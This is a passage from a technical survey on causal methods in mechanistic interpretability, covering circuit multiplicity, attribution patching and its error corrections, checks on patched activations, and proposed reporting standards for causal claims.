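If only simple maps are allowed, the result depends on which maps count as simple. In the modified late-sum network, no rotation gives perfect IIA. A rotation reads and changes a variable along the same directions, but here the information about X2 is in R, which has no effect on the output. An ordinary linear map, which may stretch and slant the axes, can give perfect IIA. One such map has the coordinates P + R, Q − R and R. In these coordinates, the base is (3, 3, 2) and the source's first coordinate is 9. Swapping it in gives (9, 3, 2), which translates back to P = 7, Q = 5 and R = 2, and the network outputs 12. Every other swap also works, although the network never adds X1 and X2.

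*Parasite Features* reports the same kind of failure in trained models. A rotation followed by a linear map allowed a subject's gender to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone are less prone to this failure, but they can miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated way.

How much to restrict the maps depends on how networks usually represent information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, but no known example of a causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model. Some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive. If a search with restricted maps fails, the network might not use the algorithm, or it might encode the variables in a form the maps exclude.

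Testing on new inputs is a better defence against the map in the theorem, which is essentially a lookup table with no entries for those inputs. In the IOI test, the learned map did well on new sentences with familiar names but had low IIA when the names were absent from training, so the result depends heavily on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

New inputs would also solve the puzzle about equal inputs. But they don't help with XOR, because it has only four inputs and the explanations were tested on all of them. The linear map in the late-sum network also works for all inputs, so a researcher would need other evidence to reject it. For example, deleting R has no effect on any output, which shows that the network doesn't use R as part of a sum.

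### Accounting for what an explanation leaves out

Méloux and colleagues point out that current tests often check only the components an explanation includes. They suggest requiring a causal justification for leaving the others out. In the OR network, this requirement rules out the circuit with only A, because forcing B to 1 can change the output. In the puzzle about equal inputs, it rules out the alignment with X2 if we may change X1 separately, since X1 can change the output too.

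This requirement can make explanations very large. Most components of a language model probably have some small effect on the output, so researchers would need to decide which effects are small enough to ignore. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also notes that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm may not determine which components represent a variable. Constructive abstraction addresses this by assigning each variable its own block of components, but the XOR mappings show that more than one assignment can pass the tests.

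Preferring simpler explanations narrows the choice further. In the second XOR network, choosing the shorter formula reduces the six mappings to two. Both use two neurons, the same one for AND but different ones for OR, so counting neurons can't distinguish them. In the OR network, preferring the simpler circuit even means rejecting the complete one if the queries cover only unmodified runs. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

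### Do different circuits compute different things?

Finding several circuits in a language model is weaker evidence of several mechanisms than it may seem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how five Pythia models copy from earlier text. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The words in each prompt came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four.

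The algorithm used to find circuits removes a connection if replacing its activation with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output. Three runs for each of the five conditions in each model gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable, so the circuits depended on word frequency.

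Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found for every band and then added those found for only one. The added connections were useful for all the bands.

| Model size | Gain in accuracy on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 410 million | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1.4 billion | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping activations between prompts from different bands also worked at least 94% of the time. To check their methods, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules that used different components, and the same methods detected the difference.

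These results are good evidence that the models copy rare and common words in much the same way, but "one mechanism" is slightly too strong a description of the circuits. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the circuits found with rarer words being larger. They didn't test for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

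Circuits that perform equally well can use different components. In the OR network, the circuit with A and the circuit with B perform identically on all unmodified runs, but information takes a different route through each. Whether they count as different explanations depends on whether the claim is about the algorithm or its location. Méloux and colleagues treat explanations that differ in either as incompatible, while Bayat Makou and colleagues emphasise the shared computation.

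Their conclusion may not apply to circuits that differ for other reasons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The model's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families, and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

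*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its conditions, several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The basic idea is that a large network has far more possible circuits than noticeably different outputs. For example, suppose 20 connections each add between 0 and 1 to an answer's score. They have 1,048,576 subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 20, so at least two subsets have totals within 0.00002 of each other. If the answer's score leads the next-highest score by more than that, exchanging one subset for the other won't change the answer.

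*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all track perfectly whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The smallest set of hidden units that carried this variable in over 90% of swaps had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Behaviour alone therefore can't identify a network's circuit. The differences aren't evidence that explanations of one network are ambiguous, because the sizes could differ even if each network had a single correct explanation.

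### Accepting several explanations

Some researchers don't think an explanation needs to be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They also acknowledge that uniqueness might be necessary for a sense of understanding.

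The comparison with mechanics works only for explanations that agree on every question of interest. The A-only and B-only circuits predict different effects from forcing A to 1. A safety team that plans to disable a behaviour by removing A needs to know whether B can also produce it.

Someone who believes that a network implements a particular algorithm also needs to know whether the evidence singles it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits, instead of only the one a method happened to find. For the OR network with only unmodified runs, this means reporting that either pathway is enough to produce the behaviour and that the data don't show which ones the network has.

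Such a set can still settle some questions. In all 24 readings of the XOR circuit, one first-layer neuron computes NAND and the other computes NOR, although which neuron computes which varies. A researcher can therefore conclude, without choosing a reading, that both neurons combine the two inputs rather than simply copying one.

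## How should observation and intervention be combined?

Ruling out rival explanations usually takes more interventions, and each one requires another run of the network. Changing each of 1,000 components separately takes 1,000 runs per input. Detecting redundant components, like A and B in the OR network, requires changing them in pairs. Testing all 499,500 pairs with 738 inputs per estimate, as in the first section, takes about 369 million runs. Some behaviours may depend on groups of three, which would take even more runs to test.

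In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) gives timings for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers for training other models. Swapping each of its 64 attention and MLP layers between two answers took about 30 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, swapping all 2,016 pairs of layers would take almost 16 hours for the same two answers. Calculating every layer's direct contribution to the score, without changing anything, took about 10 seconds.

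### Using recordings to narrow the search

Researchers can reduce the number of intervention runs by using recorded activations to choose which components to test. Keeping only the 50 components that correlate most with the output, for example, leaves 1,225 pairs. Wrongly keeping a component does little harm, since interventions will reveal the mistake. But if a component is dropped at this stage, it is never tested, and any causal role it has will be missed.

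Screening components by their correlation with the output can discard a cause and keep a component that has no effect. Suppose the output is Y = A XOR B, where A is a fair bit and B, independent of A, is 1 in 45% of runs. Flipping A always flips Y, but A's correlation with Y is only 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1. A third component, C, also computes A XOR B, with errors in 5% of runs, but nothing in the network uses its output. C's correlation with Y is 0.9, so a cutoff of 0.3 would keep C and discard A.

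Nadaf's results suggest that screens can fail this badly in real models. The score in these reward models is a weighted sum of the final residual stream, which is the sum of what each layer writes to it, so the score can be split exactly into direct contributions. Nadaf ranked the layers by the size of their contributions and by the effect of patching each layer. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in another. On a pair of answers about helpfulness, the last MLP layer contributed the most (5.60 points), but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP layer had the largest effect (30.31 points), yet a screen based on contributions would probably have dropped that layer.

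Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, with three pairs per model. The last MLP layer may have contributed about the same to both answers, which would explain why swapping its output changed little. This seems more likely than Nadaf's suggestion that late layers matter little because parallel pathways compensate, since only a normalisation step follows the last MLP layer. The value of 30.31 is also suspiciously large, because the scores of two such answers differ by only 6.4 on average. Copying activations between different texts may have put the model in a state that neither text produces.

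A screen is safer if it also tests some of the components it discards. *AtP* (2024), a study of fast approximations to patching, patches random subsets of the discarded components together. With 16,000 directions, 160 groups of 100 would cover everything once. If patching a group has no effect, either its members matter little on those prompts or their effects cancel. The effects are unlikely to cancel every time if the groups are reshuffled. Redundant pairs can still be missed, because two given directions land in the same group less than 1% of the time.

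Screening can also cover connections between components. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) infers a sparse graph of these connections, with arrows that follow the order of computation. It also works out when this takes less computation than finding the circuit by intervention, which depends on the number of component locations. Causal discovery has trouble with activations, so such a graph is safest used as a list of connections to test.

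### Estimating patches from gradients

Researchers who have the weights can make a better first guess with attribution patching. Let M be the output score, let a be a component's activation on one prompt, and let a + δ be its activation on another. Patching changes the score by M(a + δ) − M(a), and attribution patching approximates this as

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) lists how fast the score changes as each number in a changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes the procedure as two ordinary runs to record the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradients. The same three passes cover every component, so they can replace 1,000 patched runs.

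The gradient is an interventional quantity. It is what one gets by changing the activation by a tiny amount ε on a fixed input, letting the later layers respond, and dividing the change in M by ε. The backward pass calculates it from the weights, so confounding can't affect it, and only δ comes from the recordings. In the network with Y = B and inputs correlated at 0.9, regressing Y on A gives a slope of 0.9, but the gradient of Y with respect to A is exactly 0.

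But the effect of a tiny change may poorly predict the effect of a large one. In the earlier network with Y = (A − 2)², patching A from 1 to 3 leaves the output at 1. The gradient at A = 1 is −2, so attribution patching predicts a change of −2 × 2 = −4.

*AtP* identifies two kinds of component that attribution patching tends to miss. The first kind has positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, so small errors in the estimate can hide a real effect. The second kind has saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the first gets 99.75% because its score is 6 higher. If a patch makes its score 6 lower instead, its share falls by 99.5 points. The gradient gives an estimate of only 3 points, because attention barely responds to small changes in score when one position's share is near 100%. To correct this, *AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly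 and uses gradients only for the later steps.

Saturation may matter less when researchers patch whole states than when they patch learned directions. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a whole state still had 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. Patching learned directions could change attention scores much more, and much of its unwanted effect went through attention.

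In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in exact patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the normalisation layers from GPT-2 Small, which had seemed a likely source of the error, did not make the estimates more accurate.

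Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and correct for it with the next term of the expansion:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H contains the second derivatives of M, and computing the correction takes one extra backward pass. For Y = (A − 2)², the second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4 and the estimate becomes 0, the correct value. For large changes, the method splits the patch into several steps and corrects each one. The table shows the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

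| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naming the recipient (IOI) | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The single correction overshot on Pythia and doubled the error. In all five models that Zhang and Wang tested on factual recall, errors were still 32% to 64% after five steps.

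They also use the size of the correction, relative to the original estimate, as a warning sign. For Y = (A − 2)², this ratio is 4/4 = 1. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%, although only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. One GPT-2 attention head on the IOI task ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 attribution estimates would have missed it. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction raised it to 12th.

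Other variants change the gradient itself. *RelP* (2025) replaces it with coefficients from relevance propagation, a method that traces an output back through the layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this changes only the rules for the backward pass, not the forward pass.

Attribution patching may be accurate on one model but not on another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), its estimates for one robot-control model had a correlation of only 0.089 with exact patching. For changes to the direction named in an instruction, it predicted the largest positive effect of any change, but the measured effect was negative.

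Attribution patching also has a problem with joint patches, because it adds up the separate estimates for each component. For example, A OR B can be written as A + B − AB, so the gradient for each component is 0 when both are 1. The method therefore predicts that setting both to 0 does nothing, but the output falls from 1 to 0. Including the mixed second derivative, which is −1, gives the correct prediction. Zhang and Wang estimate that measuring all such interactions among n components takes around n² second-derivative calculations. In principle about n should be enough, since one calculation can return a component's interactions with all the others. That would make it practical to screen pairs, though the estimates would still be less reliable for large changes.

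### Choosing which interventions to run

When only a few exact patches are possible, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, get better results by using some of the patches on a representative sample of components than by using them all on the components with the largest estimates. Their method, Guided-AP, sorts the components by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight groups and samples equally from each. It then adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. This helps because many errors on a single prompt have the same sign.

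In layers of Gemma-2-9B with up to 14,336 neurons, correcting the estimates with 256 exact patches lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time patching the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample used for the correction has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues based the correction on the components with the largest estimates instead, the error on the IOI task nearly doubled.

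Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts. This cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%, but raised it by 52% on the IOI task in one model. Where learning helps, the authors project that it saves more computation than it uses after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

Researchers can also choose interventions that separate rival explanations. Four rules fit the log in which A always equals B: Y = A, Y = B, Y = A AND B, and Y = A OR B. Setting both components to 1 on the input (0, 0) doesn't separate them, because all four predict 1. If only A is set to 1 on that input, Y = A and Y = A OR B predict 1, while the other two predict 0. Setting A to 0 on (1, 1) then separates the two rules that remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a Bayesian version, in which researchers assign a probability to each explanation and pick the query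 they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. For a language model, the hard part is listing the candidate explanations.

The choice can also be learned from earlier searches. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning to remove connections from a network while keeping its behaviour intact. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent found faithful circuits for new behaviours without searching again.

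Choosing interventions this way affects what a patching score means. Asiaee treats the score as an average over a population of tests, and how a researcher picks components is part of that population's definition. If someone tests 1,000 components on 100 prompts and reports the largest effect, chance will usually have inflated it. Measuring that component's effect again on new prompts removes this bias.

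### Checking replacement values against the recordings

Recordings also show which activations are normal. A researcher can take replacement values from real runs on suitable inputs, then check whether the whole patched activation, including the parts left unchanged, resembles those the network normally produces. The check should cover the whole activation because two values that are each normal may never occur together where overlap is poor.

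Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is. If recorded activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of an activation h is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

If two neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the activations (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, and each value is unremarkable on its own. But their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the neurons usually move together. Patching the second neuron from a run where it was −2 into a run where both were 2 would produce (2, −2).

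Nadaf's software applies this check to patches in reward models. It labels an unusual patch "harmless" if the patch has a small effect and "pernicious" if it has a large one. These labels are only a rough guide, since an unusual patch can have a large effect through the normal pathway.

The Mahalanobis distance can also miss unusual activations. When activations lie on a circle, the centre has a distance of 0 even though the network never produces it. The distance to the nearest recorded activation would catch this case. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) compares both measures with several others, including the distance from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest recorded activations. A patched activation should be compared with natural activations for the result the patch is meant to produce. Grant and colleagues count a patched activation as divergent if it falls outside the natural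 range for the intended class, even if it would be normal for another class.

A second intervention can test whether a patch's effect depends on an unusual activation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reruns the patched network while holding every later neuron to its normal regime for the predicted class. In Grant and colleagues' small classifier, the patch worked only by switching on a hidden unit that is 0 on all natural inputs. Holding that unit at 0 would remove the patch's effect and reveal this dependence.

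It also helps to compare each ablation with other perturbations of the same size in the same place, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does. If these do just as much damage, we can learn little from the ablation about the information it removed.

### Two audits of causal claims

Researchers disagree about how much of this reasoning belongs in a published paper. In the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, 99 of the 185 claims with valid scores (53.5%) had wording that a reader could take to be stronger than the method supports. Of these, 76 were one level too strong. A typical example is a paper calling an activation-patching result "the circuit". The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied work such as monitoring.

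The share depends heavily on the coder. With identical instructions, the seven language models gave overall figures from 34.4% to 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.5, which was used for the headline figure, gave 41.9% from a fixed prompt without human oversight. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The paper's coding scheme puts "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association.

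After auditing ten papers, Lin and Liu ran an audit of 30, in which two coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Neither coder found a dedicated section on identification assumptions in any paper, but this adds little to the earlier audit because an abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one. The coders also agreed poorly on how fully papers disclosed their assumptions (0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

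Depending on how the audit settled disagreements, 19 to 26 of the 30 papers seemed to offer a validation score instead of an argument for the causal claim. For example, a high interchange-intervention accuracy shows that swapping activations usually produced the outputs the algorithm predicts, but this supports the claim that the network uses the algorithm only if the alignment search did not create the match.

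### Proposed rules for reporting

Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if it is, to name the strategy that identifies it. The paper should then list the assumptions, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. A paper on the IOI circuit would list, among others, the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the difference between the two names' scores measures the behaviour.

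In Joshi and colleagues' checklist, authors start by stating the estimand, then compare the level of their evidence with the level of their claim. They also report which alternative explanations remain, what they varied to test robustness, and where the result stops applying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds the error of the best explanation, uncertainty, and a comparison with a suitable null, such as a randomised network. Shuffling labels or rotating one layer's activations to create a null takes little computation, and 20 random draws allow a p-value as low as 1/21, just below 0.05.

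Lin and Liu acknowledge that assumption sections could turn into boilerplate. "We assume that no other pathway matters" takes no effort to write. The rule about failed assumptions is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase, because authors must say which result would still hold if an assumption failed. These requirements need not apply to early exploration, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts work that only generates hypotheses.

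### Is success on a useful task enough?

Some researchers would skip most of these rules. Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic view, which they attribute to Neel Nanda and others, that interpretability researchers should pick measurable tasks where success would advance an important goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. On this view, if a direction reliably makes a model refuse harmful requests, it doesn't matter whether that direction is the model's own "refusal variable".

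Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if whatever produced it also works for the real goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic outlook but points out that a spurious finding can still score well on a benchmark that has neither a null comparison nor a measure of uncertainty.

The pragmatic view is right about tools that make no causal claim. Testing on long prompts exposed the weakness of Google's linear probe without any theory of how Gemini recognises harm. Wider testing is often the easiest way to find such weaknesses. It works less well when nobody can sample the conditions that matter, such as jailbreaks that don't exist yet. It can also mislead someone who plans to change the network, because the tests may not reveal a backup pathway.

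### From a correlation to a stated claim

Suppose a company finds in its logs a correlation of 0.6 between refusals and activation along D, one of 16,000 autoencoder directions in a layer. The company has the model's weights, and its researchers could proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the estimand.** They choose the average change in the probability of refusal when D's value at the last token of a harmful request is replaced by its value on a matched harmless one. Everything else in that layer stays the same, and later layers respond.
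2. **Break the obvious correlations.** They write pairs of requests that differ in harmfulness but have similar length, topic and style, such as questions about killing a neighbour and killing a frozen program.
3. **Screen.** They run attribution patching on 100 pairs, then patch D and the 40 directions with the largest estimates exactly. They also patch the remaining directions in 160 random groups.
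4. **Check the replacements.** They flag patched activations that are unusual by Mahalanobis distance or by distance to the nearest recorded activation, and calculate the results with and without them.
5. **Confirm on new pairs.** They patch D in both directions, from harmless to harmful and back. A change in probability can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the bound from the first section now requires 2,952 pairs, not 738, to get within 0.05 of the true average.
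6. **Compare and combine.** They make 20 random changes of the same size in the same place on 500 of the pairs. They also patch D together with each of the 40 other directions on the original 100 pairs, to look for backups.

This takes about 46,000 passes through the model. Patching every direction exactly on just the 100 screening pairs would take 1.6 million.

If the average drop in refusals were 0.31, well above the drop from any of the random changes, the researchers could write:

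> On English requests like those tested, replacing D's value with its value from a matched harmless request lowers the probability of refusal by 0.31 on average (95% interval: 0.26 to 0.36).

The claim assumes that the test pairs represent the requests of interest and that the chosen score measures refusal. Applying it to the model's normal operation also assumes that the patches work through pathways active in ordinary runs. The claim doesn't imply that D is the only cause of refusals, or that D represents harmfulness. If the drop were only 0.12 without the flagged patches, the researchers should report both figures and withdraw the claim about normal operation until they found out why the flagged patches had a larger effect.
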